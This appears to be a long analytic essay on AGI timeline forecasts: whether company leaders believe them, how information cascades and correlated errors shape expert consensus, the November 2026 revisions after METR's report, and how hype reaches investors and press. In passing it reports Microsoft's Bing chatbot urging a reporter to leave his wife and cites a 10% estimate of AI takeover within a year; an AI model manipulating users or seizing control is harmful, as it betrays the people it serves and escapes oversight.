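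Anthropic's business plan is stronger evidence of what the company believes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the plan depends on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this, which would be a considerable legal risk if it privately thought the idea fanciful. Mowshowitz also finds that Anthropic plays down the danger in the filing and tries to sound like a normal company, which suggests that it adjusts its message to its audience.

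Amodei's appeals for restraint are harder to interpret. In September 2026 he called AI's exponential growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning sign"*. Two months later, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that appeal alongside METR's finding that his company was developing AI twice as fast. Kersting would see this as salesmanship, but someone who sincerely feared the technology and expected rivals to carry on might act the same way. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does.

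### The case that they believe it

Legg provides the best evidence of sincerity. According to Aigazine, he published a probability curve for AGI in 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind. Its expected date was close to 2028, with the mid-2020s most likely. He repeated the forecast on his blog at the end of 2011, when he had a start-up to promote, and his date has hardly changed as the incentives have grown. The 2009 version is stronger evidence because Google's purchase of DeepMind was still years away and talk of AGI was more likely to damage a researcher's reputation than to earn money.

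People who have left the companies, or turned against them, often hold similar views. Kokotajlo was a researcher at OpenAI before he became a critic of the industry (Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*), and he has often given earlier dates than Altman. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* that both men expect alarming capabilities within months. Neither Kokotajlo nor Coxon gains when an AI company's shares rise, but both gain attention when people are alarmed. Former employees also chose to join an AI company, so they are not a neutral sample.

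The evidence for sincerity is therefore fairly strong, at least for Legg and for Anthropic's leaders. It is less clear whether their access to unreleased models makes them better forecasters. If it does, outsiders and colleagues who see the same evidence should move towards the leaders' views. METR's staff saw internal data at Anthropic, and Mowshowitz considers their findings consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying. But in November 2025 Greenblatt knew of nobody at Anthropic besides Amodei and Clark with timelines as short as theirs, though many there expected powerful AI only somewhat later.

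Clark also says that he based his forecast mainly on public information. Perhaps he can't disclose the rest, but if public evidence is enough to reach his conclusion, access explains little of the difference between him and the sceptics. Access should also help most with short-range forecasts. A leader who has tried a model due for release next spring knows something about next year that outsiders don't, but much less about 2030. Todd did find that company leaders were only a little too optimistic in their forecasts for the 18 months to October 2026, but those forecasts were short-range.

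### Why motives don't settle the date

A sincere forecast can still be badly biased. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Barfield that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work at the companies developing them. Suppose that 100 equally well-informed researchers honestly expect AGI at dates spread evenly between 2028 and 2060, and that the ten with the earliest dates start companies. All ten founders would expect AGI before 2032, while the median date for all 100 researchers would be 2044. The founders would agree because only the researchers with the earliest dates started companies.

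Nor does an interest in the outcome make a forecast false. Suppose a reader gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, then hears a company leader predict it. If the leader would have said so 95% of the time when AGI really was coming by then, and 40% of the time when it wasn't, Bayes' rule raises the reader's estimate to 37%:

(0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.40) = 0.37

If financial pressure gives the leader an 80% chance of making the prediction even when AGI isn't coming, the estimate rises only from 20% to 23%. If the leader is equally likely to make the prediction whether or not AGI is coming, the estimate stays at 20%. The estimate doesn't fall in any of these cases, so readers who lower it because the prediction came from a salesman are mistaken, as are readers who take the prediction at face value.

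Evidence that others can check avoids most of this problem, and Clark offers more of it than Altman or Musk. He cites, for example, a test in which AI agents train small models to do better on a set of benchmarks. By April 2026 the best agents reached scores of 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions trained by human researchers. Whatever Clark stands to gain, others can check whether those scores are accurate and judge whether the task resembles real AI research.

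## How belief in near-term AGI spreads among people who work on AI

New staff at a leading AI company will probably find that their colleagues expect AGI sooner than most people do. Those colleagues may have evidence that outsiders lack, but recruitment and social influence may also explain their agreement, even if everyone is honest and sensible. People who believe AGI is near choose to join AI companies, colleagues share evidence and vocabulary, many people defer to respected forecasters, and doubters may leave or keep quiet.

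### The evidence for each process

In Anthropic's August poll, 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Anthropic doesn't recruit from a cross-section of adults, so how much of this gap selection could explain depends on the views of the people it might plausibly hire. If their views matched the public's and working at Anthropic changed nobody's mind, people who expected the discovery would have to be about 16 times as likely to join as people who didn't, since the odds of a "yes" are about 10 to 1 among staff and 0.64 to 1 among the public. That seems too much for selection alone. If 70% of potential hires expected the discovery, they would need to be only about four times as likely to join as the rest. To separate selection from influence, a company could poll new staff in their first week and again a year later.

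Anecdotes about selection are easier to find. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes an interview in which Tao Lin, a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team, said, "We live in a bubble." Teslo sees this as a natural result of working in a small group of like-minded people. However, Lin was explaining why he wouldn't meet people angered by automation, and one employee's remark can't show how people across a company formed their views.

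The second process, shared evidence and vocabulary, is better documented. In *Where I stand on RSI* (recursive self-improvement), Lambert (2026) argues that the competitive culture of AI in San Francisco amplifies any concern about the technology. He writes that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were already anxious about the pace of progress in 2025, and then began working alongside thousands of AI agents. He suspects that this experience explains more of the alarm than any secret breakthrough does, but says he is very unsure. Lambert's opinion has some weight because he is an AI researcher who knows the field well, but he did not measure anything.

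The vocabulary appears in published writing. After METR reported in November 2026 that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, Cotra, Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project all compared the news with the *AI 2027* scenario. A shared scenario makes forecasts easier to compare, but people who adopt it may also adopt its assumptions. When Mowshowitz explains the terms, he writes that a superhuman AI researcher would quickly lead to AI that can do everything else. This is the disputed step that Tadepalli singles out.

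People who use the same words can also miss that they disagree. In September, Lambert published a summary, made with GPT-6 Astra, of three AI researchers' answers on the Dwarkesh Podcast. John Schulman expected AI to make AI researchers ten times as productive in about two years, while Charlie O'Neill expected this to take five to ten years. By November, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a twelvefold speed-up, so they probably meant something different from the tenfold productivity gain that Schulman and O'Neill were forecasting.

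Writers sometimes say openly that they are relying on other people's judgment. In *Crunch time is now more than ever* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström responded to METR's report by quoting Cotra as one of the commentators well placed to understand it. Six days later, in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026), he wrote that an interview with Paul Christiano had pushed him further toward short timelines. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, which studies AI safety, and has led safety work at OpenAI and in the US government, so Häggström thought his words "carry considerable weight". It is reasonable to give more weight to people who know more, but Cotra was commenting on METR's report, and Mowshowitz describes Christiano's predictions as a reaction to it too. Someone who counted METR, Cotra and Christiano as three separate reasons would be counting much of the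 same evidence three times.

The evidence that doubters leave or keep quiet is only anecdotal. Lambert quotes Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, who said he was speaking up because "the level of bandwagoning towards 'singularity soon' is getting pretty wild". This suggests some social pressure, but Ngo no longer worked at OpenAI. Doubters who still work at a leading company have good reasons not to argue with it in public, whatever their colleagues think, so their silence is weak evidence of pressure from colleagues. In late 2025, Greenblatt knew of hardly anyone at Anthropic who shared its official date for powerful AI, which is some evidence against strong pressure to conform. People also leave because they are more worried than their employer, as Kokotajlo was when he left OpenAI.

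### How an information cascade forms

Deference can lead a whole group to the wrong answer even when every member reasons well. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch explained how in a 1992 paper on fads and fashions. In their model, people choose one after another, each seeing what earlier people chose but not why.

Suppose AGI is initially as likely as not to arrive by 2030. Each researcher has a private piece of evidence that points to the right answer two times in three. They take turns announcing "yes" or "no".

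1. The first researcher has nothing else to go on and announces what the private evidence suggests.
2. The second does the same if the two agree. If they disagree, the evidence is evenly balanced, and the second researcher tosses a coin.
3. If the first two announcements differ, they cancel out and the third researcher starts afresh. If both are "yes", they make the odds 5 to 2 in favour of "yes". Private evidence for "no" has odds of 2 to 1 the other way, which leaves 5 to 4 in favour of "yes". The third researcher therefore says "yes" whatever the private evidence suggests.
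4. The fourth knows that the third would have said "yes" in any case, so the third announcement adds no information. The fourth researcher faces the same odds and also says "yes", as does everyone after that.

From the third researcher on, the announcements form an information cascade, a run of people who follow earlier choices instead of their own evidence. The chance that it is wrong depends on the first two announcements:

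P(both right) = 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9

P(both wrong) = 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9

In the remaining 2/9 of cases, the two differ and the process starts again with the next pair. Wrong cascades therefore form in 2/7 of runs, or about 29%. A researcher who ignored everyone else would be wrong 33% of the time, so a thousand researchers in a cascade are hardly more reliable than one. If 51 of them shared their private evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

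A cascade is also easy to break. If someone publishes one new piece of evidence for "no" that is as reliable as each researcher's own, the odds in favor of "yes" created by the first two announcements fall from 5:2 to 5:4. The next researcher with private evidence for "no" will then say "no".

Unlike the people in this model, AI forecasters usually publish their reasons, and they give dates or probabilities rather than a plain "yes" or "no". Both practices reveal some of the evidence that stays private in the model, so a strict cascade is less likely among people who read one another's arguments. The model fits better when people read only the headline and notice who wrote it.

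### Fifty forecasters who count as two

Forecasters who never copy one another can still make the same mistake, because they rely on the same data, models or assumptions. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is r, their average is only as reliable as the average of this many independent forecasters:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

With fifty forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 50 ÷ 25.5, or about 2.

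| Correlation between errors | 10 forecasters count as | 50 forecasters count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, another forty forecasters add almost nothing, and even an unlimited number would count for no more than two independent ones. Adding someone with a different source of information helps much more.

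The formula concerns errors, and people can agree without sharing an error. If fifty people agree on the temperature because they have all read a reliable thermometer, they are right. The formula also can't show whether a shared error leads people to expect too much progress or too little. Todd found that over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred, so correlated errors had made people too sceptical, at least about the near future.

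### Who moved in November 2026

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. The next day Cotra called it the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She wrote that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, within a year. Over the next ten days, several well-known forecasters and commentators announced shorter timelines.

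The AI Futures Project moved first, on 10 November, mainly because of METR's report. Lifland and colleagues wanted to publish quickly because the subject was urgent. They warned that their modelling might contain errors but doubted that these would change the main conclusions.

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), who studies how AI might speed up its own development, became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, because it was both better at research and improving faster than he had realised. He became only moderately more confident that there would be an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after research is automated. Better AI had supplied much more research labour than he expected, and this had roughly doubled the pace of progress before any shortage of computation stopped it. He thought this ruled out the strongest claims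 that computation limits research, but that a shortage could still slow research later.

Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, changed his views the most. In June 2025 he published an essay titled "Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner". In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says that his views had changed over the previous three months, so they had begun to change well before METR's report. His main reason was AI's progress in mathematics. In about two years, AI had gone from struggling with high-school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem, without showing much sign that it could pose deep questions or invent new theories. Mathematicians value new theories highly, but AI companies mostly want any method that makes training cheaper or models better. Patel concludes that persistence on well-defined problems, which AI already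 has, is more valuable in AI research than in mathematics.

He also cites figures from the companies. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 worth by the end of August. These figures measure how much AI the researchers used, not how much they discovered with it. Anthropic reported that Claude led over 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

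*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) relies on METR's report and on Greenblatt's extrapolation from it. Greenblatt had noted that *AI 2027* reaches the same speed-up only in about March 2027, which would put the real world ahead of a scenario that many readers had thought extreme.

In an interview published on 16 November, Christiano said there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed development, and a risk closer to 10% than 1% that AI would take over in that time (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. He gave a broad reason, the path that AI development seemed to be on, and said this had been on his mind especially in the previous few weeks.

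| Who | Earlier view | View in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo, the earliest) | Likely in 2027 (all authors) |
| Häggström | Transformative change in years | Possibly within months |
| Davidson | Automated AI research further off, no date given | Soon, no date given |
| Patel | Superintelligence most of a decade away, or more | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
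| Jurkovic | No date given | Median for superintelligence perhaps early 2028 |
| Christiano | A hypothetical risk at some future time | One-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year |

### Late corrections, overreactions and doubts

Mowshowitz thought that these people were moving in the right direction, but that many of them should have done so months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their internal work was going, and he asked whether people had really needed three METR staff to confirm it before believing it. He also worried that some were now going too far and treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the default outcome rather than a real possibility. He thought any plan should work whether or not it arrives that year.

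If Mowshowitz is right about the delay, social influence had been keeping people from shortening their timelines. They may have had private evidence of faster progress but kept to the later dates that respected colleagues still gave. In the cascade model, such people start to act on what they already know when a new public signal appears, and many of them can change their forecasts at once. This would explain Todd's finding that most groups had expected slower progress than occurred, but so would a simple lack of evidence.

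Tadepalli first wrote an explanation of METR's report that largely endorsed it, but grew uncomfortable and argued on 22 November that people were changing their beliefs too quickly in response to evidence that concerned only AI research. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) warns that Anthropic had withheld important data and, with a share sale coming, stood to gain from appearing to accelerate. The article still concludes that a crude form of self-improvement is already under way.

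Readers who used AI at work raised a different objection. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) reports that one told him the progress he described was "not what I am seeing at all". Patel replied that he too had long argued that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. Patel and the reader can both be right, since AI could speed up research at Anthropic while doing little for an office elsewhere.

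Ege Erdil still gives a later date than most of the people in the table, but the gap has narrowed. By late November, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he saw about a 20% chance that AI would outperform every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. In April 2025 he had given about 2045 for remote work alone, so his forecast had also moved earlier, though more slowly.

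Lambert set out his doubts before METR's report. He expected AI to help researchers keep progress going as it became more expensive, rather than to set off an explosion. He argued that the parts of research AI can automate are too narrow, that adding agents brings diminishing returns, and that companies still face internal politics and shortages of resources. METR's finding counts against part of this argument because it suggests that partial automation has already produced a large acceleration, though it doesn't show how long the acceleration can last.

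### How to tell a cascade from good evidence

Many people can change their minds in the same direction within days, both in a cascade and in a sound response to strong new evidence. The timing in November therefore does little to show which one happened, and other signs are more useful.

People in a cascade could not defend their new view without mentioning who else held it. Davidson's argument does not rely on who else agrees, and neither does most of Patel's. Lifland and colleagues put METR's estimate into a simulation they had published earlier, so others can repeat the calculation. Jurkovic's argument relies partly on other people's views, and Häggström's relies on them more, because it depends on the judgement of Cotra and Christiano.

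The November forecasts also differ considerably, whereas followers should end up close to the people they follow. Mowshowitz read the AI Futures Project's argument that a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027 and put the probability below 50%. Davidson accepted one conclusion from METR's report much more readily than the other. Disagreement persisted, with Tadepalli publicly withdrawing some of his support and Patel inviting Erdil onto his podcast to argue with Kokotajlo.

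A third sign is how people respond to disappointing news. *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) compares talk of imminent AI doom to a Shepard tone, a repeating sound that seems to rise forever. It proposes that if the situation in 2028 feels much as it did in 2025, the community should stop and reconsider. Forecasters who only move their dates one way, or who keep AGI a few years off however much time passes, would fit this description.

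The better-known forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, reported that AI had not reached a time horizon of about eight hours by August 2025, as it would have in a fast scenario he had taken seriously. Progress had been only about 50% faster than its historical rate. The AI Futures Project has also moved its dates in both directions, and subtitled its April 2026 update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" This is good evidence that these forecasters follow the data, but weaker evidence about their readers, who may remember only the early dates.

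On these tests, the November revisions were mostly a response to evidence, with some deference among people further from the data. But that does not make them independent. Cotra thanked Greenblatt for help with her modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her draft. Lifland and colleagues used a simple model of Davidson's as one of their checks. Patel researched and wrote much of his essay with Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*. METR's report also reached many people who were ready to believe it, because belief in a fast takeoff was already common. In September, Noah Smith, introducing Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), called that belief widespread among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and safety specialists.

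Most of the revisions also depend heavily on METR's estimate, much of which readers can't check because of Anthropic's redactions. Suppose that 80% of the variance in each forecaster's error comes from error in METR's estimate, so that the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is 0.8. The six entries in the table would then count for 6 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.8), or 1.2, independent opinions. The 80% is a guess, and Patel's argument from mathematics would lower it somewhat. Still, a similar assessment of a second company would add more information than ten more revisions based on this one.

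Publishing the redacted evidence would be another test. If the evidence proved weak, people who had responded to evidence should move their forecasts to later dates within days, just as they moved them to earlier dates in November.

### Researchers outside the conversation

The people who changed their minds in November read one another's work and appear on the same podcasts. Most AI researchers are not in this group. The Atlantic reported from NeurIPS 2025, one of the field's largest conferences, that more than a quarter of 115 researchers asked did not know what "AGI" stands for.

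With a sample of only 115, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way even if the respondents had been chosen at random. A researcher can also have a view about human-level machines without knowing the abbreviation "AGI". But someone who doesn't recognise it has probably not been following arguments about when AGI will arrive. This is consistent with the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which few respondents had thought extensively about the question.

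These researchers are further from the debate and so feel less of its social pressure, but that doesn't make them better forecasters. Someone who studies medical images may have no reason to follow how quickly agents are improving at AI research. These researchers may give later dates that are more independent of the AI Futures Project's but still rest on little evidence. They can also share errors of their own, such as assuming that AI elsewhere is improving as slowly as it is in their specialty.

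## How AGI promises reach investors, the press and the public

Many investors, officials and newspaper readers make decisions that depend on when AGI will arrive, but most have little direct contact with AI research. They learn about AGI mainly from company statements and news reports of those statements.

The sociology of expectations studies how statements about future technology affect what people do now. Its central idea is that promises can reinforce themselves. A promise attracts money and allies, and whoever accepts the money has to deliver what was promised. Their work then makes the promise look more credible, which attracts more money. Harro van Lente developed this idea in the early 1990s, and *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) applies it to AGI.

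### From a promise to a data centre

OpenAI's history fits the steps well.

1. In 2018 OpenAI said its mission was to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Two years later its researchers published a paper on scaling laws, which gave investors a reason to expect that larger models would be better ones.
2. Investors responded. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership in January 2023, partly to give OpenAI the funding and infrastructure to build AGI. In April 2025 SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion, the largest that any private technology start-up had raised.
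3. The money created obligations. The 2025 round valued OpenAI at $300 billion, a price that only enormous profits could justify. OpenAI and Microsoft had reportedly even defined AGI by profits, of at least $100 billion.
4. OpenAI's work made the promise look more credible. When it launched GPT-6 Astra, Greg Brockman's "AGI era" line immediately became the headline, as Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out, although Brockman had not said that Astra passed any test for AGI.

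The last step can mislead investors. Their money will probably produce a better model even if scaling never leads to AGI, so the improvement is only weak evidence that it will.

In *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell compares AI's leaders with the alchemists who persuaded Emperor Rudolf II to fund a search for the Philosopher's Stone. But unlike Rudolf, who got nothing that worked, AI investors have paid for products that millions of people use.

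Companies can also fail to meet their obligations. In October 2026 TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). The sociology of expectations doesn't predict whether investors would leave after such a shortfall or the company would keep them by promising more.

The cycle has stopped before. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which was supposed to produce broad advances in AI. Officials hoped for new military capabilities and feared that Japan would dominate the field. The AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the large technology companies, says the programme failed even by its own standards. In 1985, no one could have predicted that failure from the promises and the money alone, and these are no better a guide to AGI today.

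### A policy built on near-term AGI

Governments have acted on AGI forecasts too. Farrell writes that prominent people in the Biden administration expected AI to start improving itself soon. He calls this the main reason the United States stopped China from buying the most advanced AI chips. He says these people believed that if America could stay ahead for a couple of years, its AI would improve rapidly and the advantage would last.

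The policy then affected what the companies said. Dario Amodei co-wrote articles about the dangers of Chinese AI, and Sam Altman warned that the United States was "barely ahead". These warnings gave officials further reason to keep the controls.

Farrell's evidence is off-the-record conversations, which readers can't check. Officials also had other reasons to restrict chips, including their military uses. The US government announced the first broad controls in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If Farrell is right about the motive, senior officials believed AGI was near before the public excitement began.

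### The stories that carried ChatGPT

Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, reconstructs how that public excitement grew. The study covers November 2022 to August 2024 and uses three kinds of material: the websites of six chatbots, public comments by 17 prominent technology figures, and 86 New York Times articles selected by hand from 866 search results. Bareis looked for recurring metaphors and stories, and found four:

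- Companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge. ChatGPT's start page invited users to "Ask me anything", though the program worked by predicting text and often got facts wrong.
- Journalists and users dwelt on the uncanny. In February 2023 the Times published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged the reporter Kevin Roose to leave his wife.
- Newspapers described a battle between technology giants, with talk of an "arms race".
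- Technology leaders spoke of salvation or apocalypse. In 2023 many of them signed open letters that called for a pause in AI training or warned of human extinction.

The Times added drama of its own by using the battle metaphor more than the companies' chief executives did. Sundar Pichai of Google told the paper that the word "race" sometimes concerned him.

The stories also reached politicians. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in a speech in September 2023. In May 2025 she told a budget conference that people had thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year". Scientists and campaign groups criticised the claim. The 2050 date is close to those from researcher surveys, and 2026 is close to the earliest dates from company leaders, so she may have presented a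 disagreement between two groups as a change of mind over time. Bareis does not show that the claim affected the budget.

Bareis acknowledges that the study has no data on investment or share prices. It also relies on one newspaper and does not measure what readers came to believe. More basically, the study is limited as evidence about AGI itself, because the same websites, headlines and open letters could have appeared whether AGI was three years away or a century away.

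The study's definition of hype adds to this problem, because it requires the promised future to be exaggerated and implausible. Anyone who calls a promise hype in this sense has already decided that it is false. The media researcher Peter Vasterman has argued for leaving exaggeration out of the definition of media hype, which would let a researcher measure a wave of coverage before checking the claims. Bareis rejects that approach and recommends giving promoters no platform instead of arguing about plausibility. That might reduce the attention they get, but it would not help anyone find out whether a forecast is right.

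### Deep hype: AGI as both near and far

Ordinary hype usually concerns a product and fades when the product disappoints. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI attracts "deep hype", whose promises of transforming civilisation at some undefined time are almost impossible to check now. Nine kinds of uncertainty keep this hype going. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what people would use it for, when it will come and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics.

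Because the timing of AGI is uncertain, promoters can call it near when they want investors to hurry and governments to stay out of the way, and far off when they want to argue that a disappointing year proves nothing. The vagueness of the promise also helps it survive a failure. If a new form of insulin doesn't work, the company that promised it has little else to offer, while a company that promises general intelligence can always point to another use.

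Belsunces Gonçalves builds this argument from statements by AGI's promoters but gives no rule for choosing them. The paper also wrongly places the open letter calling for a pause six days after Altman's Senate testimony of 16 May 2023, when the letter had appeared in March. More importantly, the paper assumes that AGI is not technically feasible, so it can't serve as evidence for that claim.

Honest uncertainty can look much like deep hype. Eli Lifland's August forecast for full coding automation, which ran from 2027 to beyond 2070, also made the milestone both near and far, but Lifland gave probabilities that others can score. A better test is whether a forecaster's date keeps moving away:

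drift = change in the forecast date ÷ time between the two forecasts

A drift of 1 means that AGI always stays the same number of years away, and a drift of 0 means that the forecast date stays fixed. Shane Legg's drift since 2009 is close to 0. So is the drift of the Metaculus median between early 2025 and December 2026, although the median moved a long way in between. Amodei's drift was about 1 between January 2025 and February 2026. The idea that AGI always stays the same distance away therefore fits some forecasts much better than others, though a single year is too short to establish a pattern.

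### Is AGI like a conspiracy theory?

In October 2025, MIT Technology Review published a harsher comparison, *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (Heaven, 2025). Heaven calls a smarter-than-human machine that can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality". On this view, people can't disprove the idea because nobody has defined it precisely and believers can always move the date.

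Heaven also points to behaviour that resembles religion. He repeats a story, in a passage that Mind Matters reprints, that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led chants of "Feel the AGI!" at team meetings. Jeremy Cohen, an anthropologist of religion, sees "forms of magical thinking" in popular ideas about AGI and links them to the religious imagery in conspiracy theories (HOLO's *AGI Hype Mirrors Conspiracy Thinking, Experts Argue* (2025)).

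Staff might chant whether they were close to success or deluded, so their chanting is weak evidence of when AGI will arrive. The claim that nobody can disprove AGI matters more, but it applies only to forecasts with no date or definition. Elon Musk's prediction for the end of 2025 failed, and Anthropic's prediction for early 2027 could also prove wrong. Conspiracy theories usually allege a secret plot, while AI companies announce their plans and publish many of their results.

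Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, points out in a passage reprinted as *Are you feeling it?* that computers and the internet already existed when people called them the future, but AGI doesn't. This is a good reason to ask for more evidence before believing a predicted date. However, every invention was once something that didn't exist, so we can't tell from this whether AGI will ever arrive.

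### The argument about inevitability

The AI Now Institute argues that talk of AGI makes the present course of AI development look inevitable. In its view, governments have an excuse not to act if they believe that another company will build AGI whenever one declines to, and the goal seems important enough to justify almost any sacrifice. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, dismissed the effect of data centres on the climate, arguing that people won't coordinate to solve climate change but AI might solve it. The institute also argues that warnings about extinction help the industry because they present AI as immensely powerful.

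Much of this argument would still hold if the early forecasts were right. If AGI were coming in 2028, governments would have more reason to regulate it, and the question of who should control it would remain. But a correct forecast would strengthen Schmidt's case. If AGI could soon provide cheap ways to cut emissions, critics could not answer his argument just by showing who profits from it. They would have to compare the benefit with the cost of the data centres.

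The institute also gives reasons to doubt that AGI is near. It reports that 84% of respondents to the 2025 AAAI survey thought the neural-network designs behind large models were insufficient for AGI. It dismisses benchmarks such as FrontierMath because they test only narrow, closed-ended questions. That objection was stronger in 2025, before OpenAI's system solved a Millennium Prize problem that mathematicians had been unable to answer.

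### A technology can be both promoted and real

People promote technologies that succeed as well as ones that fail, so evidence that AGI is being promoted doesn't settle whether the promises are true. Investors lost fortunes on internet companies around 2000, after promoters had overestimated many of those companies' profits. But the promoters were right that the technology mattered, and the internet went on to change commerce.

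Promotion may help a technology succeed. Farrell, though a sceptic, accepts that the first breakthroughs in large models might never have happened without grand visions. He compares these visions to the fear of damnation that, according to the sociologist Max Weber, drove Calvinists to work and accumulate capital. A false belief can lead people to build something useful, which is another reason successful products don't prove that the original promise was true.

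AI can also fall short of one promise while exceeding other forecasts. In the same month that TechCrunch reported OpenAI's revenue shortfall, Todd published his finding that most groups had expected too little of AI. Company leaders had expected slightly too much, and he suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, readers should have expected it in six to 18 months. Someone who calls AI "overhyped" should therefore say whether they mean its revenue, its abilities or the date of AGI.

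### How an old forecast became October's news

Forecasts also change as they pass from one publication to another. On 12 October 2026, Auton AI News published an article by Taylor Voss headlined "Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034". Voss combined Daniel Kokotajlo's January revision with the AAAI survey and a remark by François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmark. The article gives the date of each but presents them together as a current reassessment.

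| Source | As the article presents it | What the source had actually said |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AGI median moved from 2027 to 2034 | AGI median of December 2030 in January; Automated Coder median of November 2027 by August |
| AAAI survey | 76% doubt that scaling current approaches will produce AGI | The same, but about the approaches of early 2025 and with no date for AGI |
| Chollet | OpenAI's influence set AGI back five to ten years | The same, but in 2024 and about a delay, not an arrival date |

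The figure of 2034 came from a misunderstanding in January. The AI Futures Project had put a new forecasting model online, and its website by default showed results based on Lifland's estimates. Several newspapers mistook these for Kokotajlo's own view. The Guardian's story, which the Irish Examiner also ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. By October, Voss was citing 2034 as Kokotajlo's median for AGI.

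Reporters also compared two different kinds of forecast, since the old date, 2027, was the year the group had thought most likely and the new one was the model's result with median settings. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrected both mistakes the same month. Kokotajlo's AGI median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of two to three years, not seven. The group accepted that it had not made its old medians prominent enough and changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's estimates.

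The correction was almost nine months old when Voss's article appeared. By then the group had published two more updates, in April and August, both of which moved its dates earlier. Voss could not have known that in November the same forecasters would expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. But when forecasters revise their dates every few months, reporters need to date each quotation and check for a newer forecast.

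TechRadar ran Chollet's old remark as its quote of the day on 3 October, nine days before the article (Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). Voss placed the remark next to benchmark scores for GPT-6 Astra, a model that did not exist when Chollet spoke. The remark is also not a forecast of when AGI will arrive, since AGI could arrive in 2030 even if it would otherwise have come in 2022.

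Claims can also become stronger as others repeat them. Heaven wrote that AGI is "a lot like a conspiracy theory", but his magazine's headline leaves out "a lot like". A repost, Genetic Literacy Project's *The fear that AI machines will soon be smarter than humans* (2025), calls that fear "just another conspiracy theory".

Research reviews can simplify too. Sarma and colleagues describe a "consistent shift toward earlier estimates" in surveys of AI researchers, but the dates they list moved later at first, from around 2050 to 2061.

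### Do expert statements change the dates people expect?

All these accounts assume that promises, warnings and news coverage change what people believe, but there is very little direct evidence that they do. There appears to be no published experiment in which researchers showed a random group of people an expert's AGI date and measured how much their own forecasts changed.

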